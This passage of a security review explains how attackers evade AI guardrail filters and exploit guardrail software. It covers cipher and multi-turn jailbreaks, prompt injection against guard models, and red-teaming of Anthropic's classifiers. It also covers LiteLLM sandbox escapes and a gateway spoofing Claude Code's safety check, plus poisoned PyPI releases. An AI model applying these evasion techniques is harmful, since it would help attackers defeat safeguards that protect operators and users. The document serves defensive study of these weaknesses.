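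With one light disguise, the probe detected harmful content in 8 of 100 harmful prompts that one guard model let through, and in 7 of 100 that the other let through. Training the guard models to give better verdicts could help with these prompts, because the information is already in the model. With true ciphers, neither guard model blocked more than 2 prompts in 100, and the probe could not show whether either had understood any of them. If a guard model cannot read a text, training it to give better verdicts won't help, so the application has to decode the text first or refuse it.

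Attackers can get past a filter by writing in a language other than English, because the main model may understand dozens of languages while most of the filter's training examples are in English. Sharma and colleagues therefore translated some of their training examples and included translated attacks in their tests.

Attackers can also spread a harmful request over several turns, because many filters judge only a single message or short passage. Even a filter that receives the whole conversation will miss this if the attacker asks for each piece in a separate conversation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, point out that someone who knows how the pieces fit together can assemble something forbidden from harmless answers, so the filter may judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent the harm. The researchers recommend ordinary security measures, such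 as limiting who has access and monitoring what each user does.

Finally, the content being checked can interfere with how a guard model interprets its task. Most guard models share the weakness that makes chatbots open to prompt injection. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) found that, for each of five guard models, this interference could get through at least 93% of the harmful items the model normally flagged. Retraining one of the models greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

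Evading a filter can make the main model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but it scored 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer. Guessing would score about 25%. The difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find one that reduces accuracy less.

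### False blocks and delays

Some attackers want the chatbot to stop working. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a filter block legitimate users by triggering false positives. The attacker either adds text that the filter will flag or corrupts the examples used to train it. According to the paper, users can remove the threat by inspecting their own software and its configuration files, which suggests that the attacker must first insert something into them. A shop's chatbot may be easier to attack. If its search brings up product reviews, one review that the filter flags could block every answer about that product.

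An attacker can also overload the filter. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) warns that a flood of complex requests can slow or stop a language model service, and recommends limiting how many requests each user can make. Guard models that write out their reasoning are especially vulnerable because each check takes longer. If the system lets messages through when the filter times out, an attacker can also use a flood to get harmful messages past it.

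A limit on requests reduces retries. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker limited to ten attempts has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% for 100 attempts. However, the attacker may be able to open more accounts.

### Can a weaker filter catch everything the model understands?

A filter has to run fast and use little compute, so it is usually much smaller than the model it protects. The model may therefore understand a disguised request that the filter can't. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a mathematical version of this idea in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

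The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that nobody can finish before a set number of steps without secret information. In the version they use, the solver starts with a number *r*, squares it, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The solver does this *t* times, which gives

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. If *r* is 3 and *n* is 55, the first four results are 9, 26, 16 and 36. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so extra computers don't help. The person who made the puzzle knows that 55 is 5 × 11 and can use this to take a shortcut. Anyone can factor 55, but real puzzles multiply two enormous prime numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to recover them with an ordinary computer.

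Ball and colleagues prove that the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt can carry both a hidden request and a puzzle whose solution unlocks it. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and obey the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist, which is a common assumption in cryptography but is unproven.
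- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter has no full access to the model's internal workings.
- There are many different innocent prompts in which to hide a request.

The model in the proof also behaves in a contrived way, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. They built it to look for a hidden puzzle in each prompt, solve it and follow the result. The theorem therefore shows that no fast, external filter can protect every possible model. It doesn't show that every model has such a weakness, or how easily an attacker could find one. A second theorem covers filters on replies, even those slower than the model, but it relies on a definition of harm constructed for the proof.

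The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates what the theorem proves, and the proof relies on an artificial model. But the difference in ability between filters and the models they protect is a practical weakness. The article describes an attack, led by Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley, that exploited this difference to get past the filters of several commercial chatbots without real cryptography. Zhang and colleagues credit Fairoze's group with defeating four commercial systems and 14 open guard models.

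### Limits that do not depend on speed

Glukhov and colleagues had already argued that some policies are impossible to enforce perfectly, however powerful the filter. No algorithm can predict, for every possible program, whether running it will cause a particular behaviour. A chatbot can write programs, so no filter can perfectly enforce a ban on harmful ones. They add that a user can ask the model to encode its reply, and a filter that sees only the reply then can't determine what it means to that user.

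Suppose a model can produce any text of any finite length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) states that a filter can block every forbidden reply and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given reply breaks the policy. An algorithm can check replies against a list of banned phrases, but none can decide for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action.

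The theorem does not rule out a perfect filter for real chatbots. They limit the length of their replies, so the number of possible replies is finite, and a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter, although the theorem gives no practical way to write it. The theorem also sets no minimum for a filter's average error, which could be extremely small in ordinary use.

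A program can also enforce a rule perfectly for specific actions if it checks each action and can stop it. For example, ordinary code can reject every refund request made more than 30 days after delivery, even though no filter is certain to recognize every message that might get the shop's chatbot to grant a late refund.

A low average error does not by itself protect against attackers. Amer and colleagues express this as

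expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

where α is the share of uses that come from attackers, σ is their chance of getting a forbidden reply past the filter, and λ is the least that each success costs. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who succeeds 10% of the time at a cost of $500. The expected loss is at least 5 cents per use, or $5,000 over 100,000 uses, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with ordinary customers.

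Measurements in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) are consistent with the theory. Giving filters more computing power reduced the rate of harmful replies, but the rate levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. This doesn't prove that the rate would also level off with a better kind of filter.

### The defenders' reply

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published an account of a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible attack. Vassilev advises defenders to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

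Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to build filters that withstand deliberate attacks. The first version was meant to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model then generated examples of each kind, which Anthropic varied by paraphrasing, translating and adding known jailbreak techniques. The results were used to train two classifiers, one that checks the user's prompt and another that scores the reply at every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold.

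Anthropic then recruited red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of the jailbreaks they reported got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable in a real product.

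An improved version blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and the 95% comes from a fixed set of automated attacks. The red-teamers had attacked the impractical prototype, so the hours they spent are not direct evidence that the improved version would withstand human attackers.

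The bounty programme also exposed an ordinary software bug. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked. The bug was in the surrounding code, which let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, found that attackers could get past the earlier design by splitting up a request or disguising the reply. In the new design, a single classifier checks the reply together with the prompt, which helps because an encoded reply can be meaningless on its own.

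The final version reduces computation by checking exchanges in two stages. A probe inside the main model screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It can also read the model's internal workings, which violates an assumption of Ball and colleagues' main theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that this filter works, though it may still fail.

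The table compares the designs. A high-risk finding is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk findings | Findings per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
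| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are large, and a refusal rate of 0.05% is only one request in 2,000. The improvement in security is less certain. Red-teamers tested the final version for about 1,736 hours and made far fewer queries than they did against the earliest design. If the two were equally secure, we would expect red-teamers to make about 3.7 high-risk findings against the final version, and there would be about a 12% chance of their making one or none.

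Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort, though bounty hunters had found none in 569,000 queries. The single finding against the final version is encouraging, but it doesn't show how the system would fare against the best-equipped attackers.

### Why a narrow filter may hold better

Few ordinary conversations resemble requests for help with chemical weapons, so a filter for that subject can be strict without blocking many people. Sharma and colleagues did, however, find more false positives on chemistry questions. General moderation is harder because an angry customer and an abusive one often use the same words.

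A narrow subject also lets developers concentrate their money and effort. Anthropic could generate large amounts of training data on one subject, pay people to attack the filter for thousands of hours, and use the main model's internal calculations. A business that calls another company's model usually cannot use that model's internal calculations.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on their goal. Someone trying to make a weapon needs many detailed and correct answers, and may not know enough to spot the wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a process with many steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6%. Disguising requests in ways that make the model less accurate lowers this attacker's chances further.

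A person who wants to embarrass a shop needs only a screenshot of one offensive reply, which doesn't have to be accurate. Anthropic's results are therefore weak evidence that a general filter would stop such a person.

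## What flaws have been found in the guardrail software itself?

An attacker can exploit a bug in a guardrail component's code instead of trying to get a message past the component. Since 2024, security researchers have found several such bugs, most of them in Guardrails AI and LiteLLM. Each has a CVE number, a public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability.

### A configuration file that could run programs

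Guardrails AI lets developers describe the reply they want in a RAIL file, which uses XML, a text format that marks up data with tags. A line in the file might name a validator and its settings, such as a maximum length. Instead of a fixed value, developers could also write a setting as a Python expression in curly braces, such as a short calculation. The framework passed the text between the braces to `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code, and used the result.

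The framework did not check what that text would do. An attacker could hide a program in a setting of a RAIL file and recommend the file on a forum, according to *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024), an advisory from the AI security company HiddenLayer. A developer who loaded the file would run the program on her machine with her permissions. A chatbot's customers could not exploit this flaw unless the application accepted RAIL files from them.

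HiddenLayer first contacted Guardrails AI about CVE-2024-45858 on July 8, 2024, and the company fixed the flaw in version 0.5.10, released on September 17. HiddenLayer lists versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as vulnerable, but NVD's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, extends the range up to 0.5.10. Because 0.5.10 contains the fix, developers should assume that versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.9 are all vulnerable.

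Another flaw in RAIL files that summer came from an XML feature that lets a document include the contents of other files on the computer. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-6961* (2024), a RAIL document from an outsider could use this feature to leak private files. Snyk's *XML External Entity (XXE) Injection Affecting guardrails-ai package, versions [,0.5.0)* (2024) lists 0.5.0 as the fixed version. A developer could easily miss the flaw because GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* omits it, although GitLab has a separate page about it.

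Most validator settings are numbers, words or lists. Python has a safer function that reads such values and rejects executable code, so the framework could have supported most settings without `eval`.

### A script that ran during installation

Developers used to install validators from the Hub, Guardrails AI's registry, with one command. Each validator came with a manifest, a short file that described the package and could name a script to run after installation, for example to download a model the validator needed.

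Guardrails AI used a Hub package's manifest to locate a script, then ran it without checking the manifest or the script, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026). Anyone who could publish a malicious package to the Hub could therefore run code on every machine that installed it. The May 2026 entry covers versions up to 0.6.7.

The install script gave a malicious publisher limited extra power, because a validator is Python code and could do damage as soon as an application used it. But the script ran earlier, often on a developer's computer or on a build server, which prepares software for release. Those machines may hold keys that the running chatbot doesn't have. The script also ran when a developer installed a validator just to inspect its code.

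It is unclear whether Guardrails AI has fixed the flaw. In June 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) said no solution was available, and Arawa's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026), a copy of the public record with its history, lists no fix or workaround from the company. Guardrails AI had already released versions later than 0.6.7, but the published range of affected versions may end there only because 0.6.7 was the newest version somebody tested. A scanner that relies on this range would not flag a later version, even if that version still ran the script. The company's move from the Hub to PyPI should make the old manifests obsolete, but none of these records confirms that.

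### Does the installation flaw deserve a 9.8?

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-347* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives the installation flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The number comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A scorer answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, and each answer has a numerical weight. In version 3.1, the formula for a flaw whose direct effects stay within one system is

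score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × K × P × U

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. If the flaw has no impact at all, the score is zero.

C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, meaning how much an attacker can read, change and shut down. Each is 0.56 for high damage, 0.22 for low and 0 for none. The other letters measure how easy the attack is:

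- V is 0.85 if the attack works over a network and 0.55 if it needs something on the local machine, such as a file that the victim opens.
- K is 0.77 if the attack is simple and 0.44 if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.
- P is 0.85 if the attacker needs no account, 0.62 for an ordinary account and 0.27 for an administrator's.
- U is 0.85 if nobody else has to do anything and 0.62 if a victim has to act.

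For the installation flaw, the scorer rated every type of damage as high and, on every other question, chose the answer describing the easiest attack. This gives scores of 5.87 for damage and 3.89 for ease of attack, which add up to 9.76 and round up to 9.8.

The answer that no victim has to act is doubtful, since somebody has to install the malicious validator. For the RAIL flaw, where the victim has to load a file, HiddenLayer answered that a victim does have to act. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) also counts opening a malicious file as user interaction. NeMo Framework is a separate product from NeMo Guardrails. The table shows how the score for the installation flaw changes with the answers.

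| Answers | Score |
|---|---|
| As published: network attack, no account, no victim action | 9.8 |
| The victim has to act | 8.8 |
| The victim has to act, and the publisher needs an ordinary account | 8.0 |
| The victim has to act, and the attack counts as local | 7.8 |

A score of 8.8 seems right, because the installer fetches the manifest over the network and a victim has to start the installation or set it up. The best argument for 9.8 is that a build server may install validators automatically, with nobody present, but a person still had to choose the package and put it on the server's list. The difference matters because scores from 9.0 are "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and a company may use those labels to decide what to patch first.

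A CVSS score doesn't estimate how likely an attack is, but a separate system, EPSS, predicts the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31233* puts that chance at about 0.6% for this flaw. Halo Security's *Guardrails AI could allow internal attacker to execute malicious code on systems* also describes attacks as unlikely, because the flaw is in a developer's tool rather than a service open to the internet. The flaw poses little risk to organizations that have never installed anything from the Hub.

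### LiteLLM's sandbox for custom checks

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own guardrails as short Python functions. The shop could use one to hide order numbers. Before turning a guardrail on, the administrator can send its code and a sample message to a test endpoint, which is an address on the server. The server then runs the code and returns the result.

This feature is designed to run submitted code, so it needs a sandbox, an environment where code can do only a few permitted things. LiteLLM's developers wrote their own sandbox, which gave the code a small set of approved functions. The test endpoint also rejected code if its text contained any forbidden words.

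In February 2026, the security firm X41 D-Sec found a way for code to escape the guardrail sandbox in the LiteLLM gateway. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-40217. The firm's report, *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM*, states that escaped code has the same rights as the LiteLLM process. In the default version for Docker, a system for packaging and running software, that process runs as root, the account with the fewest restrictions. An attacker could therefore read the keys for every model provider and the conversations that pass through the gateway.

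LiteLLM's developers left Python's built-in functions for opening files and loading other modules out of the set of approved functions. However, Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* points out that Python adds its built-in functions automatically unless a program explicitly replaces them. The submitted code could therefore access all of them, and on the test endpoint only the search for forbidden words restricted their use.

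### Why forbidden words cannot contain Python

A deny-list permits everything that isn't on it, so it has the same weakness as a content filter's word list. The problem is worse with program code.

The search examines the code before it runs, but Python can assemble a name from pieces at runtime, so the complete forbidden word need not appear in the code.

Python also keeps many links between its objects. Even an approved function that looks harmless has a link to the module that defines it, and a program can follow that link to functions that were never approved. The developers would have to find and block every such path, including any that a new version of Python may add, because an attacker needs only one.

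Finally, a Python program can alter its own functions after Python has translated them into bytecode, the simpler instructions that Python runs. X41 D-Sec's escape combined this technique with the others, so the code that ran differed slightly from the code that had passed the search.

LiteLLM's developers replaced the word search with RestrictedPython, a library that analyses a program's structure and permits only certain operations. This design is better because it is more likely to block anything the developers forgot to consider, but sandboxes can still fail. Snyk's *Template Injection Affecting jinja2 package, versions [,3.1.6)* (2025) describes how a malicious template could escape the optional sandbox in Jinja2, a widely used Python tool for filling in text templates, and run any Python code. The gateway therefore also needs to be isolated from the rest of the system.

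### Saving a guardrail without the checks

Administrators test a guardrail through one endpoint and create or update it through others. The create and update endpoints did not apply the test endpoint's protections, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026), which reproduces the LiteLLM project's advisory for CVE-2026-59821. Obsidian Security found that these endpoints didn't search for forbidden words, so an attacker could submit a malicious program without disguising it. LiteLLM ran the program as soon as it saved the guardrail, and the guardrail could run again on later requests.

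An attacker normally needed administrator rights to do this. But if the operator had never set a master key (the gateway's main administrator password), LiteLLM could give those rights to anyone who contacted the server.

The project fixed this flaw in version 1.82.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* explains that the create and update endpoints now apply the same code checks as the test endpoint. Those checks were still weak at that point because the word search they used was easy to evade. The project added a proper sandbox in version 1.83.10.

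One of these flaws almost certainly has two CVE numbers. Obsidian Security reported the problem with the create and update endpoints in February and counted it as part of CVE-2026-40217. CVE-2026-59821, whose description matches Obsidian's, appeared in July, more than four months after the first patch. A company that updated its software only when a new CVE appeared would have left the server exposed for those months.

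The published scores for CVE-2026-59821 range from low to high.

| Scorer | CVSS version | Damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM project | 4.0 | Low | 2.1 (low) |
| GitLab | 3.1 | Low | 4.7 (medium) |
| Red Hat | 3.1 | High | 7.2 (high) |

GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) and Red Hat rated the attack equally easy, so their scores of 4.7 and 7.2 differ only because they rated the damage differently. Red Hat argues that an attacker who can run any program inside LiteLLM can read, change or stop everything LiteLLM handles. This is convincing, and the project's own advisory also describes arbitrary code execution and exposed secrets. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists both the 2.1 and a 7.2. A company that sorts its patches by score could rank this one near the top or bottom, depending on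 which score its software uses.

### How an ordinary user could become an administrator

Only administrators, whom the shop presumably trusts, could exploit this flaw on its own. Obsidian Security found two more flaws in LiteLLM that removed this restriction.

CVE-2026-47101 let ordinary LiteLLM users reach all administrators' endpoints, including the ones that run guardrail code. LiteLLM gives each user a role and lets users create their own access keys. A key can have a list of the endpoints it may use, so a developer can restrict it to sending messages to a model. But when a user's role didn't allow a request, LiteLLM accepted it anyway if the endpoint was on the key's list, and users could put administrators' endpoints on that list.

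CVE-2026-47102 let any LiteLLM user who could reach the endpoint for editing account records become an administrator. The endpoint checked that users were editing their own records but didn't check which fields they changed, and one of those fields was the user's role. The administrator of a single organization within LiteLLM already had access to the endpoint, and an ordinary user could get access with a key obtained by exploiting CVE-2026-47101.

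The endpoints that ran guardrail code relied on an earlier check in LiteLLM to turn away everyone except administrators, so nothing else stopped a user who got past it. On February 24, LiteLLM's developers added a separate administrator check to the guardrail endpoints. From version 1.82.0, an ordinary user had to become an administrator before running code.

Even with these flaws fixed, Obsidian Security showed that a LiteLLM administrator can still take control of the server, because LiteLLM lets administrators connect tools by starting programs on it. Obsidian calls this a trade-off rather than a bug. The shop should therefore give the administrator role only to people it would trust with the whole server.

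Obsidian Security also showed, in a demonstration on its own equipment, that an attacker who controls a gateway could run commands on a user's computer without having to manipulate the model. The researchers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to a model through a LiteLLM server they had taken over. When a user typed a one-word greeting, the server replaced the model's reply with a request to run a command. It also altered the information Claude Code used for its safety check so that the command appeared to be allowed, and Claude Code ran it.

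### Which rights and which version?

Published accounts of CVE-2026-40217 disagree about who can exploit it. X41 D-Sec's summary refers to any authenticated user, and the common score of 8.8 assumes an ordinary account. But X41 D-Sec's own workaround advice says the test endpoint needs the master key, and the project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026), says an attacker needs an administrator's credential by default. On its own, then, the flaw requires administrator rights by default, which would give it a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.2. The 8.8 better describes the flaw combined with the ones that let an ordinary user in.

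The advisory's text gives 1.83.11 as the first fixed version, but its list of affected versions stops before 1.83.10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026), another copy of the advisory, links to 1.83.10 as the patched release, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) also gives 1.83.10. Obsidian Security confirms that 1.83.10 contained the new sandbox, so 1.83.11 appears to be a mistake.

Some ways of creating an overpowered key remained until 1.83.14, released on April 25, 2026, so neither version is the best to install. The table shows what an ordinary user needed in each range of versions.

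| LiteLLM version | What an ordinary user needed to run code on the server |
|---|---|
| 1.81.8 to before 1.82.0 | A key that reached the administrators' endpoints |
| 1.82.0 to before 1.83.10 | Such a key, then the administrator role, then a sandbox escape or another administrator feature |
| 1.83.10 to before 1.83.14 | No published method, though users could still create some overpowered keys |
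| 1.83.14 and later | No published method, with all three flaws fixed |

### Attempts recorded by a honeypot

The AI security company Zenity Labs runs honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers send to them. Its *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports that these honeypots received 569 requests to LiteLLM's test endpoint between April 15 and May 24, 2026. The requests were attempts to break in, and they don't show that anyone got into a real company's server.

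Most of the requests were also very simple. On April 15 alone, the decoys received 520 identical requests containing a harmless function that returned a fixed value. A successful reply would have shown that the key was valid and that the server ran submitted code. Zenity traces this kind of probing to two internet addresses, so the total of 569 is a poor measure of how many people were involved.

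Serious attack code arrived in May, some of it trying to copy the access keys stored in the server's environment and some trying to run commands. Zenity Labs tested the captured code on its own copy of LiteLLM 1.83.0 and found that two versions escaped the sandbox. One returned a secret the researchers had planted, and the other ran a command. The word search blocked the crudest versions, which contained undisguised forbidden words.

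All of this attack code still needed an administrator's key. The senders guessed 47 different keys, including the example key in LiteLLM's documentation. They also sent 64 requests without a key, possibly to find servers that had no master key. Replacing the example key with a long random one would have protected a server from this guessing, but an ordinary user could still have exploited the other flaws.

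The probes began a week after X41 D-Sec published working attack code on April 8. LiteLLM had acknowledged the report in February and promised a fix by the end of the following week, but none was ready when the agreed period of secrecy ended. According to Obsidian Security, the developers added the new sandbox to LiteLLM's code on April 15 and released it in a stable version on April 22, though Zenity gives April 15 for the release. By Obsidian's dates, the attack was public for two weeks before a stable release stopped it. Until then, users could block the test endpoint and restrict access to the server, as X41 D-Sec had advised.

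### Products with few recorded flaws

Other guardrail products have much shorter vulnerability records. Snyk's *nemoguardrails vulnerabilities* lists one flaw in NeMo Guardrails itself, a high-severity path traversal in versions before 0.9.1, which NVIDIA released in July 2024. In a path traversal, a program fails to check that a file name supplied by someone else stays inside the intended folder, so a carefully chosen name can lead to private files elsewhere on the machine. Safety's *vulnerability ID* 72352 also records a path-traversal fix, but readers need an account to see the details. Neither record specifies which part of NeMo Guardrails was vulnerable or who could have exploited it.

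Snyk's *nemoguardrails* page listed no known security issues in version 0.19.0, released around the end of 2025. PyPI Stats, a site that tracks Python packages, listed no known vulnerabilities in version 0.3.16 of LLM Guard. There also appears to be no published advisory for LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system for AI agents introduced by Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) in *LlamaFirewall*.

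These short records are weak evidence that the products are safe. A flaw appears in a database only after someone finds and reports it, and the databases don't show how many people have looked. LiteLLM's record is longer partly because at least two security firms examined it closely in the same month. Obsidian Security chose it because it was popular and an earlier supply-chain attack had shown how important it was. An archived project such as LLM Guard may attract less attention, and it has no active maintainers to publish an advisory if someone finds a flaw.

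A flaw can also lack a CVE because the paperwork was slow. LiteLLM's developers had fixed all the flaws Obsidian found by April 25, but the two that gave users extra rights had no CVE numbers until Obsidian asked another organization for them on May 20. For nearly a month, a scanner that matched installed versions against CVEs could not have flagged either one.

### Rules that run as programs

The flaws that allowed code execution in Guardrails AI and LiteLLM both arose because developers and administrators treat configuration files, plug-ins and custom rules as data, but the software runs some of them as code. A developer might carefully review a new program but load a RAIL file from a forum without reading it, because it looks like a list of settings.

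GitLab's *CVE-2026-40320* (2026) describes a flaw in giskard-checks, a library for testing AI systems. One of its checks takes a rule written as ordinary text, such as a requirement that replies be polite. The library processed this text as a Jinja2 template, which can contain instructions, without using the optional sandbox. A developer who loaded rules from a shared project file could therefore have run an attacker's code without knowing that rules could contain code.

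Guardrail software is prone to this mistake because every business wants different checks, and letting customers write small programs is an easy way to support them all. Many checks don't need a program, though. A rule that stops the shop's chatbot from offering refunds after 30 days needs only a number and a comparison. If the file format allowed nothing else, an attacker couldn't use it to run code.

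## What happened when guardrail packages were poisoned?

Attackers added malicious code to official releases of LiteLLM in March 2026, Guardrails AI in May, and LiteLLM again in October. Each time, the code was only in the files that users downloaded, not in the project's source code on GitHub. An attacker who can change a release this way doesn't need to find a bug in the package, because everyone who runs the release also runs the attacker's code.

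### How a package reaches the shop's server

Most open-source projects keep their source code in a repository on GitHub, a website that records every change to the code. To release a new version, a build system packs a copy of the source into a compressed archive called a wheel and uploads it to PyPI. When the shop's developer installs the package, a program called pip downloads the wheel and unpacks it into a folder called site-packages, then does the same for every dependency.

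PyPI accepts uploads from anyone with a valid credential for a project and doesn't check that a wheel matches the source code on GitHub. Someone with a stolen credential can therefore build a wheel on a laptop and publish it under the project's name, and pip will install it like any other version.

An attacker can steal useful credentials at every stage.

| Place | Typical credentials | What a thief can do with them |
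|---|---|---|
| A developer's computer | GitHub token | Change the source code or start the build system |
| The build system | PyPI upload token, signing key | Publish a malicious version under the project's name |
| A user's machine | Keys for model providers and cloud services | Copy data, run up bills, or move on to other systems |

Many people who install packages also publish their own. If a poisoned package steals their publishing tokens, the attacker can use the tokens to poison those packages too. Malware that spreads this way automatically is called a worm.

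### Fifteen extra lines in Guardrails AI

According to the company's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-xmpw-2vmm-p4p6* (2026), an attacker published version 0.10.1 of Guardrails AI on PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on May 11, 2026. The advisory warns anyone who installed that version on May 11. But many servers keep their logs in UTC, where it was already about 1 a.m. on May 12, so a developer who searched those logs only for May 11 would not find the installation.

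The security company SafeDep recovered the poisoned wheel from a mirror, a server that keeps copies of PyPI's files. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) compares the wheel with version 0.10.0. The attacker had added 15 lines to the end of one file and changed nothing else. Python runs that file whenever a program imports the package. On Linux, the new lines downloaded a second program from the attacker's website and ran it. They did nothing on Macs or Windows computers, which spared many laptops but few servers, since most servers run Linux.

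The security company Gurucul points out in *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* that the attacker could replace the second program without publishing another version of the package, because the program was on a website. This also made it harder to find out what the program did, since SafeDep could not get a copy before the website became unavailable. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), a record supplied by Google's open-source security team, the package stole credentials, tried to remain on the machine, and spread to every other package it could reach.

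Security researchers found the malicious version within about two hours. PyPI then quarantined the whole project, so users couldn't install the clean versions from there either. Guardrails AI told users to go back to 0.10.0 and install it from GitHub in the meantime. It also announced that on May 13 it would cancel every API key for its validator Hub and for Snowglobe, another of its services. A clean successor, 0.10.2, was available by June 5, when NVD published its entry for the incident, CVE-2026-45758.

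The warnings reached public databases at very different speeds. Google's record appeared less than five hours after the upload. GitHub's advisory database followed on May 19, and NVD more than three weeks after the attack. A company whose scanner relied only on NVD would have been warned too late to limit the damage. Scanners should therefore also use records of malicious packages, which are usually published without waiting for a CVE number.

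### Why checks on installation missed it

Some security tools install a new package in a sandbox and watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a connection to an unknown server. This works well when malicious code runs during installation, as it did in the many packages the same attacker poisoned on npm, the JavaScript registry.

Installing a Python wheel only unpacks files, so version 0.10.1 would have done nothing unusual in a sandbox that only installed it. The 15 lines would have run later, when the shop's chatbot started and imported Guardrails AI on a server with real credentials. To catch this, a tool has to read the package's code or import the package and monitor what it does. An import test on a Mac would still have missed it. Reading the code would have worked better, because the attacker had left the website's address and the command in plain text.

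Import-time code runs only if a program imports the package. The attacker also poisoned Mistral AI's Python package that night. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but its maintainers told users they were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never imports that package.

A poisoned package can run malicious code whenever anyone starts Python in the environment where it is installed, even to run a program that doesn't use the package. It can do this with a file in site-packages whose name ends in ".pth", which Python reads each time it starts. These files normally list other places to look for packages, but Python also runs any line in them that begins with "import".

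LiteLLM's attackers used both methods. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code only in the gateway's own program. The next version, 1.82.8, published in March, added a start-up file that ran with every Python process, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. October's version used start-up files again, which made it awkward to remove. Because pip is written in Python, a developer who ran it to look for the poisoned package would have started the malware again. For this reason, ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体*, which reports an analysis by the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, warns against simply reinstalling the package.

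### Who gave the attacker access to Guardrails AI?

Early and later accounts differ on how the attacker got the credentials to publish Guardrails AI. In a May 12 update, SafeDep called the source of the credentials "unknown". It had found that the attacker published the package without starting the project's release process on GitHub. The malware in the npm packages looked for npm and GitHub tokens but not PyPI ones, so it wasn't an obvious explanation for the theft. SafeDep suggested that the attacker might have taken PyPI credentials from a compromised build system.

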